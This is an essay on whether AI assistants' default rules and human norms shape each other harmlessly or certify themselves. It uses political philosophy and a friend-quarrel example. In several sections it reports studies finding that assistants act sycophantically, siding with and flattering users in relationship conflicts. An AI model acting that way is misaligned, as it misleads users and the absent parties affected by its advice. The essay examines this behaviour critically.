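# When AI rules and human norms shape each other: ordinary coevolution or self-certification

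## How AI rules and human norms come to depend on each other

An AI behaviour rule is a standing rule for how an AI system responds to a kind of request. The provider, the company or body that sets the system's rules, may have written it down, or it may exist only as a habit the system acquired in training. Human norms are shared expectations about how people should act, which people uphold by approving and disapproving of one another. Providers often defend their rules by citing such norms or users' approval. Yet people who consult an assistant every day may come to expect and approve of different things, partly because of its rules. A provider that cites their approval is then relying on approval that its own rule helped to produce.

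A user might ask an assistant who was in the wrong in a quarrel with a friend. The friend pulled out of a long-planned trip at short notice, the user sent an angry message, and the two have not spoken since. The assistant has heard only the user's account. It may take the user's side, present the friend's side, or decline to judge and help the user think about what to do next. A human confidant faces the same choice, and people have views about which response a good confidant gives.

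Requests like this are common enough to matter. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. Roughly 6% were requests for personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships. Relationship requests were under 1% of all conversations, but the sample still contained about 4,500 of them.

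### Public justification among people who disagree

It is hard to decide whether any of the three responses would make an acceptable rule when people disagree about what friendship requires. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus spent much of his career on the general form of this problem in human society. He asked how one person can demand that another obey a moral rule when the two are free and equal and neither has natural authority over the other. In *Précis* (2013), a summary of his book *The Order of Public Reason*, he argues that the demand is compatible with freedom only if each person's own reasons support the rule, and that otherwise some people are using morality to run the lives of others.

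Political philosophers call this requirement public justification, and they disagree about which reasons count. On the older consensus model, associated with John Rawls, all reasonable citizens must share the reasons or at least be able to appreciate them. Gaus defended the convergence model, on which people may accept the same rule for quite different reasons. Schultz-Bergin (2021) states the principle in *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?*: an arrangement *S* is justified in a public *P* only if each member *i* of *P* has sufficient reason *R*ᵢ to endorse *S*. On the convergence model, *R*ᵢ can vary from person to person. One person might, out of religious duty, want the assistant to put the absent friend's case, while another might want this because it tends to end quarrels sooner.

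Private reasons can also count against a rule. A defeater is a reason, by a person's own standards, to prefer having no rule on the matter to having this one. Someone can dislike a rule, or rank it last, without having a defeater. Schultz-Bergin gives the example of friends choosing a restaurant. The vegan among them would rather eat at a plant-based place than a steakhouse, but may accept the steakhouse for the sake of the company. She has a defeater only if she would rather skip the dinner than eat there. Schultz-Bergin uses this distinction to answer the critic David Enoch, who argued that in a diverse society somebody will object to everything, so no law could ever pass. A person with a defeater would rather give up the benefits of a common rule than accept this one, and people will do that less often than they complain.

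The eligible set consists of the candidates against which no reasonable person has a defeater. Gaus narrows it slightly by dropping any rule that everybody ranks below some other rule in the set. He also applies the test to moderately idealised people rather than to people as they are. *The welfare-convergence dilemma* (Li and Wong, 2025) summarises the version held by Kevin Vallier, another convergence theorist, in which the reasons that count are those people would affirm if they were adequately rational and informed.

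The scheme needs some adjusting before it fits an assistant. People are blamed for breaking Gaus's rules, whereas a user can override many of an assistant's defaults and ignore any of its advice. But breaking the norm alongside the default does bring blame. Vallier explains in *The Social Philosophy of Gerald Gaus* that Gaus saw friendship as a moral relation held together by norms such as trustworthiness, and people resent a friend who breaks them. The absent friend also has not agreed to the assistant's rule and cannot change its settings. The idea of "no rule" needs adjusting too, because between people it means that each acts on their own judgement. An assistant always gives some reply, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices" because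 so many people send it similar messages. For an assistant, having no rule can only mean that its replies follow no settled pattern.

Suppose, then, that three people rank the options for the quarrel as follows.

| Person's standard | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to condemn anyone unheard | Put the friend's case | Decline to judge | No settled rule | Take the user's side |
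| Outsiders should keep out of quarrels, and above all be predictable | Decline to judge | Put the friend's case | Take the user's side | No settled rule |
| An upset person needs comfort | Take the user's side | Put the friend's case | Decline to judge | No settled rule |

Taking the user's side is ruled out because the first person would rather have no settled rule than that one. The other two options remain eligible, but the three people disagree about which is better, and the test gives no way to choose between them. Gaus's answer is selection by coordination, the process by which people settle on one eligible rule because others are following it. Each person does better by following whatever rule others follow than by holding out for a favourite, so once one option gains followers, the reasons for joining them grow. Game theorists call this an impure coordination game because everyone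 wants to coordinate but people prefer different rules. The rule people settle on is then the justified one for that society, although from an impartial standpoint it was no better than the alternative.

Gaus was content to let social evolution select among eligible rules, but convergence theorists do not accept every way of selecting a rule. Schultz-Bergin notes that an eligible rule remains unjustified if the decision procedure that imposed it is not publicly justified. Li and Wong, in a dispute about the welfare state, worry that if many rules remain eligible, morally irrelevant factors will determine which one is adopted, and the result may be little more than a truce. A company's choice of default could easily be one of those factors.

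### The loop in four steps

AI rules and human norms can come to depend on each other in a loop. A provider sets a default, and people's expectations shift as many of them encounter it daily. The provider then cites those expectations as its reason to keep the default.

A default is what the system does unless the user asks for something different. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points". OpenAI and Anthropic have both stated defaults that bear on the quarrel. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI announced that when a user asks a question like whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help the user weigh the decision rather than give an answer, which is close to declining to judge. Anthropic holds that Claude should not give confident verdicts based on a one-sided account.

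AI systems do not always behave as their written rules say they should. Anthropic's researchers used an automated classifier to look for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user excessively. They found it in 9% of guidance conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships, where Claude often agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong. Other companies' models are sycophantic too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In the paper's 2025 preprint, the sycophantic model's replies were also less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or that person's point of view. So in a good share of quarrels, the models in effect follow a rule of taking the user's side, though neither company wrote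 such a rule. The behaviour users encounter can influence them whether or not it follows a written rule.

This differs from ordinary bad advice in scale. A confidant who always agrees affects only a few people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, refers to systems that interact with hundreds of millions of users, and a default applies to every conversation unless someone asks for something else. Two people in a quarrel may consult the same assistant, and if it sides with whoever is typing, both will come away believing they were right.

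Some experimental evidence suggests that people's expectations then change. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 592 people discussed a personal problem with either an affirming AI or a neutral one, then predicted how a talk with a friend, partner or relative about the same problem would go. Those who had used the affirming AI expected to work harder to be understood. In a separate three-week study with 1,364 participants, people assigned to the affirming AI ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

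These effects are small, and they concern individuals' expectations rather than a norm that a whole society upholds. The team also tested whether a single affirming conversation made people blame the other party to a conflict more, and found no increase. Still, the effects are relevant here because participants had started to judge their confidants against the AI.

AI rules and human norms come to depend on each other when AI shapes people's expectations and those expectations are then used to justify the rules. OpenAI says it revises its Model Spec as it learns more about users' preferences and from public feedback, which has included a survey. Askell and colleagues appeal to a broader source. They write that, to judge what is good for a user, Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life, including the common view that flattery is corrosive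 and honesty is a form of care. Most of that wisdom is far older than any chatbot, so for now the appeal is hardly circular. It would become more so if people's ideas of a caring friend came increasingly from talking to AI assistants.

Providers don't have to take this last step. OpenAI and Anthropic have both treated some of what pleased users as a fault to correct. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and said it would consider long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. Anthropic used its findings to build training scenarios for later models. Sycophancy in relationship guidance fell by half between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, although the researchers could not say how much of the fall the new training caused.

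### Causal and justificatory circles

Two different circles are at work here. In the causal circle, rules influence norms and norms influence rules. This is a claim about what happens, and it needs no one to defend anything. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes it in general terms: AI systems reinforce some norms and introduce others, while user feedback, regulation and retraining alter the systems. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put a version into mathematics. In their model each user has a personal assistant, which keeps an estimate of the user's values. At every step the estimate moves part of the way towards the user's values, and the user's values move part of the way towards the estimate. If those were the only forces in the model, user and assistant would drift into agreement from almost any starting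 point, and their agreement would be no sign that the values were good ones. (The full model has other forces, including friends and a changing environment.)

The justificatory circle arises when someone defends a rule by citing norms or approval that the rule helped to produce. A provider can be part of the causal circle without arguing in this one. It might defend putting the absent friend's case on the ground that the friend has interests too, and that defence would stand even if every user hated the rule. Appeals to popularity are not always circular either. In another of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try affirming, neutral and challenging AIs in short conversations, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. That choice may be poor evidence of good advice, but the affirming rule had little part in producing it unless earlier use of chatbots had already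 shaped the participants' tastes.

A justificatory circle can also be harmless. If a rule changed people's views by giving them experience of its merits, their approval is still some evidence that the rule is good. Self-certification is a justificatory circle in which people would have approved of the rule whether or not it deserved approval. Such a circle is "vicious", while a circle is "benign" if people could still have rejected an undeserving rule. A benign circle normally needs an independent check, which is a source of judgement on the rule that the rule has not itself shaped. The absent friend's own account of the cancelled trip might serve, or the verdict of people who have never used the assistant. "Vicious" and "benign" describe how much the approval is worth as evidence, so a vicious circle may by luck support a good rule, and a benign one may leave a mediocre rule in place.

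### Choosing among eligible rules and changing which are eligible

Feedback from an AI rule can change two things that are easily confused. The first is which eligible rule people settle on. In the table, putting the friend's case and declining to judge both remain eligible, so something else has to settle the choice between them. If a large provider makes declining its default, people may get used to confidants who decline, and the norm may settle there. Two of the three people would have preferred the other option, but no one's standards have changed, and no one has ended up under a rule they had a defeater against.

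Feedback can also change the eligible set. Suppose assistants take the user's side for several years. The first person, who thought it wrong to condemn anyone unheard, gradually stops minding and now ranks that response above having no settled rule. The third person, used to comfort on demand, comes to see any defence of the friend as a betrayal and now ranks putting the friend's case below having no settled rule. Taking the user's side is now in the eligible set, and putting the friend's case no longer is. Nobody was forced to change their view, and each person's new view is sincere. The assistants' rule now passes the test, although it failed by the standards people began with.

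Moderate idealisation gives limited protection against this. It corrects for missing facts and faulty reasoning, so it would catch a user who dropped an objection because the assistant had misdescribed the friend. But someone whose standard has itself changed may have the relevant facts and be reasoning well. Some changes in eligibility are also legitimate, because people drop defeaters when they learn something. A user who once found it insulting to hear the absent friend's case might discover, after a few reconciliations, that hearing it helps, and a good test would take that discovery into account. The experiments cannot yet distinguish these cases. Ibrahim and colleagues measured effort and satisfaction, and either could change while a person kept every defeater they had before.

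There are three competing views of how AI rules and human norms shape each other. The first is that this is ordinary coevolution, the same process by which people and their languages and laws have always shaped each other. The second is that it is self-certification, because the rules shape the standards people use to judge them. The third is that either description can be true of a given rule, depending on conditions such as who controls the default, how fast norms change, and whether people can leave or object.

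## The view that this is ordinary coevolution

On this view, it is normal for an AI assistant's default to help produce the approval its provider later cites. People have always formed their standards while living under rules, then used those standards to decide whether to keep, bend or drop the rules. Assistants would be a new source of rules in this old process. Most arguments for the view come from writers on law, language, logic and politics who did not have AI in mind, so applying them to an assistant's defaults takes some care.

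### Norms made inside practice

The English jurist A. V. Dicey argued in 1905 that laws shape public opinion at least as much as public opinion shapes laws. He reasoned that every law rests on some general idea, and that Parliament gives that idea prestige by enacting the law, even when legislators meant only to fix a small practical problem.

Dicey used family law as one example of law and opinion shaping each other. The Divorce Act of 1857 made divorce easier to obtain, but Dicey thought it also gave national backing to the idea that marriage is a contract, which people should be able to dissolve when it fails. He linked that change in feeling to the Married Women's Property Acts of 1870 to 1893. Those Acts strengthened the belief that women should be roughly equal to men before the law, and that belief encouraged more legislation. Dicey found law and opinion so mixed together that he could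 not say which had done more to produce the other. Few people today think married women's property rights are suspect because earlier laws helped make them popular.

The process can start almost by accident. In 1833 the House of Commons granted a little under £20,000 to two religious societies running schools for the poor, without a worked-out scheme. By Dicey's day the country was spending about £18 million a year on compulsory and still largely denominational schooling, and he traced the oddities of that system to the first grant. A default that a developer picks for convenience could become a norm in much the same way.

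Language needs even less planning than law. Bertrand Russell pointed out that words cannot have got their meanings from "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders", since the elders would have needed a language to hold the debate. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis explained how a practice could keep itself going without any agreement or authority behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition. A regularity *R* in how people act in a recurring situation is a convention if the following conditions hold and it is common knowledge that they do:

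- everyone conforms to *R*;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform to *R*;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform to *R*, so long as at least all but one do;
- everyone would prefer that all conform to some incompatible regularity *R′*, if at least all but one conformed to that instead.

The condition about *R′* makes conventions arbitrary, since another convention would have served. English speakers call a cow a cow because other English speakers do, and those others have the same reason. These reasons are circular, but nobody considers this a flaw in English.

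This view falls short as a defence of AI rules because it explains where norms come from without showing that they are good. The marriage law that Victorian reformers replaced had also developed through practice, and many people raised under it approved of it. Dicey noticed a worse pattern. When a law fails, people who accept its principle can always say that it did not go far enough. If whipping does not stop theft, they call for flogging, then the pillory, then the gallows. This pattern in ordinary English law is close to self-certification, because believers took failure as a reason for more severity when it should have counted against their belief that severe punishment deters.

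Lewis's account also fits an assistant less well than it fits a language. Arbitrary norms are easy to accept when people's interests coincide, and speakers share an interest in understanding one another. In a quarrel, interests often conflict. Someone quarrelling with a friend might like their own assistant to take their side and the friend's assistant to put their case to the friend. The encyclopedia describes a similar objection to Lewis from the economist Robert Sugden, who showed that a practice can become established even though each person would prefer others not to follow it. In his example, whoever already holds a disputed item fights to keep it and the other person gives way.

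A defender of ordinary coevolution can concede both points and still hold that a rule is not objectionable merely because it has shaped the people who judge it, since every rule people live under does that. The philosopher of science John Norton argues similarly about evidence in *Circularity*. He holds that a critic who finds a circle must still show that it does harm, and that the circles in a mature science do none. On Dicey's account, the circle never closed completely in English law because dominant opinion always met what he called counter-currents, made up of surviving older convictions and new ideals taking hold among the young. Jeremy Bentham published his attack on the usury laws in 1787, Parliament repealed them only in 1854, and by 1900 it had passed an Act that partly revived them. Throughout that period, some people held standards that did not come from the law then in force.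 Whether people who use assistants every day keep comparable counter-currents is an empirical question that cannot be settled from the history of English law.

### A circle that lawyers live with

Dicey and Lewis describe causal circles, but customary international law also has a circle in its justification. A custom binds states only if they generally follow it and do so because they regard it as law. The International Court of Justice applied this test in 1969, in a dispute between West Germany and its neighbours Denmark and the Netherlands over how to divide the North Sea bed. Many states had drawn boundaries at equal distances from their coasts, but the court held that this was not enough to bind West Germany, because nobody had shown that those states believed the law required it.

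This makes it hard to explain how a new custom could begin. The first states to follow it as law would be wrong, because it is not yet law, and the eventual rule would seem to rest on their mistake. A common answer is that these states need not believe the rule already exists. They can act on the claim that it should be law, and other states can go along or protest. In 1945, for example, the United States claimed the resources of the continental shelf off its coasts. Other coastal states made claims of their own, and by 1969 the court treated a coastal state's right to its shelf as settled law. Lawyers have not agreed on a solution to the puzzle, but they still use custom.

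A provider could describe its default in these terms, as a proposal about how a good confidant behaves that becomes the norm if people adopt it. The comparison is weakest when it comes to silence. A foreign ministry has lawyers who watch for new claims, and a state that objects persistently while a custom is forming is generally not bound by it, so a state's silence is some evidence that it accepts the custom. But a user may not know that the assistant could have responded differently. In an example reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language. Burge thought that they were still following a convention, and he seems right. But we would not say that they had chosen their language over others, or that they were content with it because they had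 judged its merits.

The defender can reply that protest among states is also far from perfect. Small states keep quiet because they lack staff or fear a powerful neighbour, and lawyers do not reject every custom that formed during such silence. That seems fair, but it only shows that a circle can tolerate some missing objections. With an assistant, nearly all objections might be missing, including the absent friend's.

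### Mutual correction

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman went further and argued that a circle can supply all the justification a rule needs. He was working on David Hume's problem of what entitles us to expect the future to resemble the past. He began with deductive logic, arguing that a rule is justified if it fits the particular inferences people make and accept, and an inference is justified if it fits the rules. He admitted that this looks flagrantly circular, but held that the circle is virtuous because rules and inferences can correct each other. Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, quote his account: "A rule is amended if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept", and people reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman thought the same held for predictions. John Rawls later called the state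 in which rules and judgements agree "reflective equilibrium".

This could easily work for the quarrel. Suppose an assistant has a rule to present the absent friend's side. A user describes a friend who has been threatening her, and the assistant explains how things might look to him. Almost everyone would reject that reply, and the rule would gain an exception. A principle can also correct a judgment. A user may enjoy hearing that he was right, then discount the verdict when he notices that it breaks a principle he would not give up, that nobody should be condemned unheard.

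Goodman's defence works only if rules and judgments can each correct the other. If users' rejections never change the rule, or if users always come to accept whatever the assistant does, eventual agreement between users and the rule shows only that one side gave way. OpenAI's withdrawal of its over-agreeable ChatGPT update shows that rejections can sometimes change a rule. But users cannot amend the rule themselves, and the provider decides which of their reactions count.

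Even when people correct rules and practices against each other, they can settle on a bad rule. Stich and Nisbett raised this objection to Goodman, drawing on psychological research of their time. Many gamblers believe that a number becomes more likely the longer it fails to come up. Their bets fit this rule, and they would endorse it if asked. Henry Coppée endorsed it in his 1874 logic textbook, where he taught that if a face of a die has not come up, it becomes more likely with each throw. By Goodman's test, the gamblers' rule and their bets justify each other.

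Another of their examples is closer to the way people might judge an assistant. Psychologists gave subjects figures like these and asked whether a treatment worked:

| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 581 | 83 |
| No treatment | 287 | 41 |

Many subjects said that the treatment worked, since so many treated patients had recovered. But 87.5% of both the treated and the untreated patients recovered, so the figures are no evidence that the treatment did anything. The subjects were also willing to endorse the faulty rule behind their answer. People who talk through their quarrels with an assistant and later make up with their friends could make the same mistake about the assistant's rule if they don't consider how often people make up without the assistant.

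Goodman's defenders can answer that these rules are not in a *stable* equilibrium, because the gambler will give up his rule once he is shown that it conflicts with his other beliefs. Stich and Nisbett grant that people can often learn better, but they still think Goodman's account needs repair. Their own version gives a central place to experts whose authority people accept. Carvalho has since argued that mutual adjustment is the only justification induction needs, provided that the adjustment is described more carefully than Goodman described it.

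For AI rules, this dispute depends on where correction comes from. The gambler needs a teacher who does not share his fallacy, and the subjects needed someone to point at the bottom row. Users of an assistant can get the same help from friends, books, or the person they quarrelled with. If they increasingly take such doubts to the assistant as well, they will be asking it to correct its own rule. Goodman's circle could still be virtuous then, but someone would have to show that the assistant would supply evidence against that rule.

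### Arbitrary choices among acceptable rules

Goodman needed rules and judgements to fit each other closely. Gaus required much less, because he thought that several rules could be acceptable to everyone and that it might be acceptable for the choice among them to depend on chance. As Vallier recounts in *The Social Philosophy of Gerald Gaus*, Gaus at first wanted to use democratic procedures to choose among such rules. He then saw that people also disagree about procedures, and that justifying a procedure for choosing procedures starts a regress. So he turned to selection by coordination and accepted that the outcome would depend partly on historical accident.

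Suppose a popular assistant declines to judge quarrels because its developers found that behaviour easier to test, and people settle on the same norm. On Gaus's account, the two people in the quarrel example who would rather hear the friend's case still cannot complain that anyone is imposing an alien morality on them. This would be a good answer to the charge of self-certification if AI feedback affected only the selection of norms.

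Gaus thought a rule needs more than a wide following to be binding. The political theorist Russell Hardin had traced social order to conventions that people keep largely out of self-interest. In reply, Gaus set out what makes something a genuine moral rule for a person. She must recognise that the rule applies, usually have a motive to follow it rather than pursue her own goals, and believe that enough people follow it and expect her to do so. She must also endorse it on the basis of her own moral convictions. Taking the user's side is therefore not a genuine moral rule for someone who thinks it wrong to condemn anyone unheard, however many people have grown used to it.

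But if years of agreeable assistants wear that conviction away, her convictions will support the rule and every condition will hold. Gaus takes people's standards as given and shows that an arbitrary choice among the rules they can accept is harmless. His argument does not cover a rule that changes which rules they can accept. The defender might reply that human practices do this too, as the Divorce Act did, and often for the better. That is true, but the reply gives up Gaus's argument and returns to Goodman's, because we then need to know whether people could still have corrected the rule.

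Even among eligible rules, the choice may be less innocent than Gaus suggests, because social evolution may favour whoever is already strong. The disagreement can be illustrated with payoffs from a standard game in which two people want to meet but prefer different restaurants. One person might get 2 if the norm is to put the friend's case and 1 if it is to decline, while another gets the reverse, and both get 0 if no common norm emerges.

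| How the norm gets chosen | Person who favours the friend's case | Person who favours declining |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's default is declining | 1 | 2 |
| Provider's default is the friend's case | 2 | 1 |
| One coin toss that both follow | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Each picks at random, separately* | 0.67 | 0.67 |

*With the odds at which neither could gain by changing their own.

Both people do better under either default than under no norm, so neither has a defeater. But one of them gains less than the other, and choosing the default by coin toss would have been fairer. This hardly matters for a single rule, but a provider sets many defaults. If it leans the same way each time, the same people will keep gaining less, even though every rule passes the test. The provider may lean towards defaults that keep people using its product.

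Gaus's account of how norms evolve includes a safeguard against people who exploit others, which Costa (2017) reconstructs in *Context Dependence in Gaus's Evolutionary Account of Public Reason*. In a society where people simply follow rules, defectors prosper and multiply because they benefit from everyone else's cooperation without contributing. If some people also punish rule-breakers, defectors lose this advantage. Once defectors are few, the punishers seldom need to punish, so they can persist too. Gaus took experiments in which people turned down money to punish a stingy partner as evidence that such punishers exist.

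Costa concludes that Gaus's account may still be right but that these experiments do not establish it. People's willingness to punish depends heavily on conditions such as anonymity, which experimenters commonly impose and which hardly resemble life in a modern society. It also depends on what other offers were possible. In one experiment, a proposer offered a responder 20% of a sum, and if the responder rejected the offer, both got nothing. The rejection rate was 44.4% when the proposer could have offered an even split instead, and 8.9% when the proposer's only alternative was to give everything away.

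People accept a lopsided deal more readily when they think whoever made it had no fairer option. The experiment did not involve AI assistants, but the result also suggests that users who assume an assistant could hardly behave otherwise may accept a default they would resent if they knew the provider had passed over a better one. A default also spreads without anyone having to enforce it, so punishers have little opportunity to resist.

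A defender of Gaus can partly answer this by pointing out that powerful actors can choose only among eligible rules, so the worst they can impose is a rule that everyone still prefers to having none. But this limit holds only while the eligible set stays fixed, and a provider whose defaults shift people's standards can loosen it. Vallier notes that Gaus allowed in his last book that some social orders, like social media, emerge by design. An assistant's default looks much more like one of these than like a custom that nobody chose. The argument from arbitrary selection still applies to it, but the way the provider chose it needs a separate defence.

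### Why freezing the rules would be worse

A provider worried about this feedback loop might freeze its rules at people's present standards. The rules would still shape users, who could no longer change them. Dicey described a similar problem with Parliament before 1832. Opinion had been moving towards reform for more than thirty years, but the unreformed Parliament could not turn it into law. Abuses piled up until a burst of legislation removed many of them at once.

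Developers usually give an AI model its values by collecting people's preferences as data or by writing principles into a document. In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI safety researchers, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) criticises both methods for treating values as fixed objects that developers can extract and insert. She thinks norms are the changing product of a social system in which people discuss what is acceptable and punish what is not. She argues that groups do well when their institutions keep norms stable enough for people to rely on and flexible enough to meet new situations.

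She therefore wants AI to have what she calls normative competence, the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what it accepts. Humans can do this anywhere. A graphic designer hired to draw German soldiers of 1943 would know, or ask, whether the client was a history professor or the creator of a musical like *Hamilton*. A model with a rule against drawing only white men may produce something absurd. Her laboratory is testing whether a newly arrived AI agent learns a group's norms better if it pays special attention to what members punish.

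A newcomer can learn a village's norms by watching the villagers because the villagers did not learn those norms from the newcomer. But if an assistant that talks to most of a population infers people's norms from reactions it has helped to form, it will partly be detecting its own influence, as in the model by Tomašev and colleagues. Hadfield's argument counts against static rules, but it does not settle whether the feedback would be benign if an adaptive system also changed the norms around it.

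Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, take up that problem in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would agree on one ethics. They borrow the image of a quilt from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Communities with different values are the patches, and conventions and institutions are the stitches that let them live together without converging. In their view, an AI system should fit the community in which it operates. They propose giving systems more information about their context, letting communities customise them, having them keep adapting to feedback, and spreading authority over them across many overlapping bodies.

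They also ask what would happen if AI became powerful enough to shape or manipulate the feedback. They want feedback mechanisms that are robust and decentralised, and that grow stronger when something tries to manipulate them, rather than a search for one true objective. This is a design goal, not yet evidence that such mechanisms work. Still, it implies that a provider should avoid an arrangement in which one company sets the default, collects the reactions and decides what they mean.

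Customisation would partly solve the problem in the quarrel example, because each of the three people could have an assistant that suited them and no single default would have to serve them all. It would do less for the absent friend, who lives with the consequences of someone else's assistant. Leibo and colleagues recognise that communities' norms affect outsiders. One of their examples is a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They look to courts, legislatures and habits of compromise to manage such conflicts, but no such institution mediates between two friends who each have their own assistant.

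Their account also gives a reason not to infer too much from stability. They say that a social arrangement can last because people think it legitimate, but also because of coercion, inertia, or the efforts of powerful people who benefit from it while others resent it. Many people may only be behaving as if they agree. This is a serious problem for a provider that cites the survival of its rule as proof that people endorse it, though not for a theory of how people manage to coexist.

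A provider could keep updating its rules without following every reaction it gets, for example by giving more weight to people its assistant has influenced least. Someone who sees the process as ordinary coevolution can welcome that, since human institutions are selective too. Hadfield points out that a written constitution is of little use without procedures for deciding who may argue a case, what evidence counts and how judges resolve their disagreements. An assistant that adapts to changing norms would need comparable procedures, beginning with a way to decide which of its users' reactions count as evidence about its rules.

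## The view that the rules certify themselves

Critics who think that AI rules certify themselves say a provider should discount any user approval that its own rule helped to produce. They can grant that rules have always shaped the people who judge them, but they argue that approval from people a rule has shaped is a poor reason to think the rule acceptable.

### When power produces acceptance

The British philosopher Bernard Williams made this argument about states. He began from the axiom that might does not make right, so a ruler's ability to coerce people does not justify coercing them. But a strong ruler can also drill people into accepting a justification. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams 2005) therefore adds what he calls the critical theory principle, which says that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if it results from "the coercive power which is supposedly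 being justified."

Williams had set out the conditions more fully in the chapter *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique* of *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). One party has more power than another, and some story justifies the difference. The weaker party generally accepts the story, but the basic cause of their acceptance is the stronger party's power. Their acceptance then does not make the arrangement legitimate, and the arrangement is to that extent unjust. The stronger party need not be lying. Williams thought that conspiracies of priests and kings were too blatant to need a principle, and he was more interested in societies where both sides believe the story. A provider could likewise sincerely think that its assistant is a good confidant.

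Williams admitted that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" power. Critics often notice that an arrangement benefits the powerful and conclude that this is why people accept it, which assumes what they need to prove. Another worry is that a belief can be true however people came by it. He therefore turned the principle into a question for the people who hold the belief: would they give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it?

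Suppose a user has come to think that a good friend always takes your side. She then learns that the assistant she talks to takes everybody's side, including her friend's, and that its developers trained it to get good ratings from users. If learning this would make her drop the belief, her approval of the assistant is little reason to keep its rule of taking users' sides, but it is a stronger reason if she would keep the belief because of how her friends have treated her over the years.

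This test does not require anyone to imagine a world without influence, which is an advantage when the subject is AI, because every possible reply from an assistant influences the user somehow. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had proposed asking what people would accept in a discussion free of illegitimate power. Williams replied that nobody can say in advance which kinds of power are illegitimate, since even a good argument has power over the person it persuades.

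### Shaping the people who are meant to be in control

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom made a related charge against business in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In theory, people in a market democracy control companies by choosing what to buy and by electing governments that regulate them. Lindblom argued that companies use their money and their standing with officials to influence what people buy and vote for. He called this "circularity" because companies partly shape the wishes that ought to control them.

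He thought the problem was worse on what he called grand issues, such as private ownership of industry or the distribution of wealth, because companies largely agree on them and few people with comparable resources argue back. On narrower questions, companies often want different things and argue with one another in public, so people hear several sides.

Lindblom's distinction applies well to AI, though he was not writing about it. Rival providers may disagree about whether an assistant should comfort people or challenge them, and a user who tries several can compare. But every provider gains if people come to see it as natural to take a quarrel to an assistant, so competition among providers will do little to make users question that.

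People can also come to approve of their situation without anyone persuading them. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if someone has unconsciously adjusted it to fit what they can get. Williams mentions an old story of this sort, that the working classes were as satisfied as the rich because they would not have appreciated finer things. He replies that we can then ask what kept them from appreciating finer things.

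Elster warns critics that rulers can benefit from people's resignation to a bad situation without having caused it, so the benefit does not prove that they did. His account also suggests a test for adaptive preferences, because he thought they tend to reverse when the options change, while preferences learned from experience do not. A user who has only known agreeable assistants might say she doesn't want to hear her friend's case. If she then used an assistant that presented it and soon came to prefer that, her earlier preference was probably adaptive.

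The comparison with the fox is loose, though, because the fox could not get the grapes, while a user can usually hear the friend's case by asking for it. She is more likely to have forgotten that she can ask, or never to have thought of it. If her preference survived a change of assistant, it might be a lesson from experience or just an ingrained habit.

### A test that could not have failed

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave an example that shows more exactly what is wrong with this kind of approval. He imagined a driver, Roxanne, who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. She sees that it reads "full" and believes that the tank is full, so she concludes that the gauge is right this time. After doing this for many days, she decides that the gauge is reliable. It happens to be reliable, but she hasn't learned that it is, because she never compared its readings with anything else.

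Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell me you love me*, suggests that Roxanne went wrong by running a "no-lose investigation", one that could support her conclusion but could never undermine it. He appeals to an old idea in epistemology, which he states as "If an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either". He also observes that people who say she needed an independent check, such as a dipstick, rarely explain what "independent" means.

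A provider would be in Roxanne's position if its users had learned what makes a good confidant entirely from its assistant, and it then asked them whether the assistant was one. Real cases are less extreme, because users do complain, and OpenAI withdrew its over-agreeable update. So it helps to measure how close a test is to one the provider cannot fail.

Suppose a provider has written 200 rules and, unknown to it, 100 are acceptable and 100 are not. A rule is acceptable if it meets the standards people held before living under it. If users approve 90% of the acceptable rules and 30% of the unacceptable ones, they will approve 90 acceptable rules and 30 unacceptable ones. The provider started with even odds that any given rule was acceptable, and users' approval of a rule raises its confidence in that rule to 90 out of 120, or 75%.

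Now suppose people get used to most rules they live under, which lifts approval of unacceptable rules to 80%. Users then approve 90 acceptable rules and 80 unacceptable ones, so approval raises confidence that a rule is acceptable only to 90 out of 170, or about 53%. The table adds two other possibilities and shows what the provider should conclude if users disapprove.

| How often unacceptable rules win approval | Confidence after approval | Confidence after disapproval |
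|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

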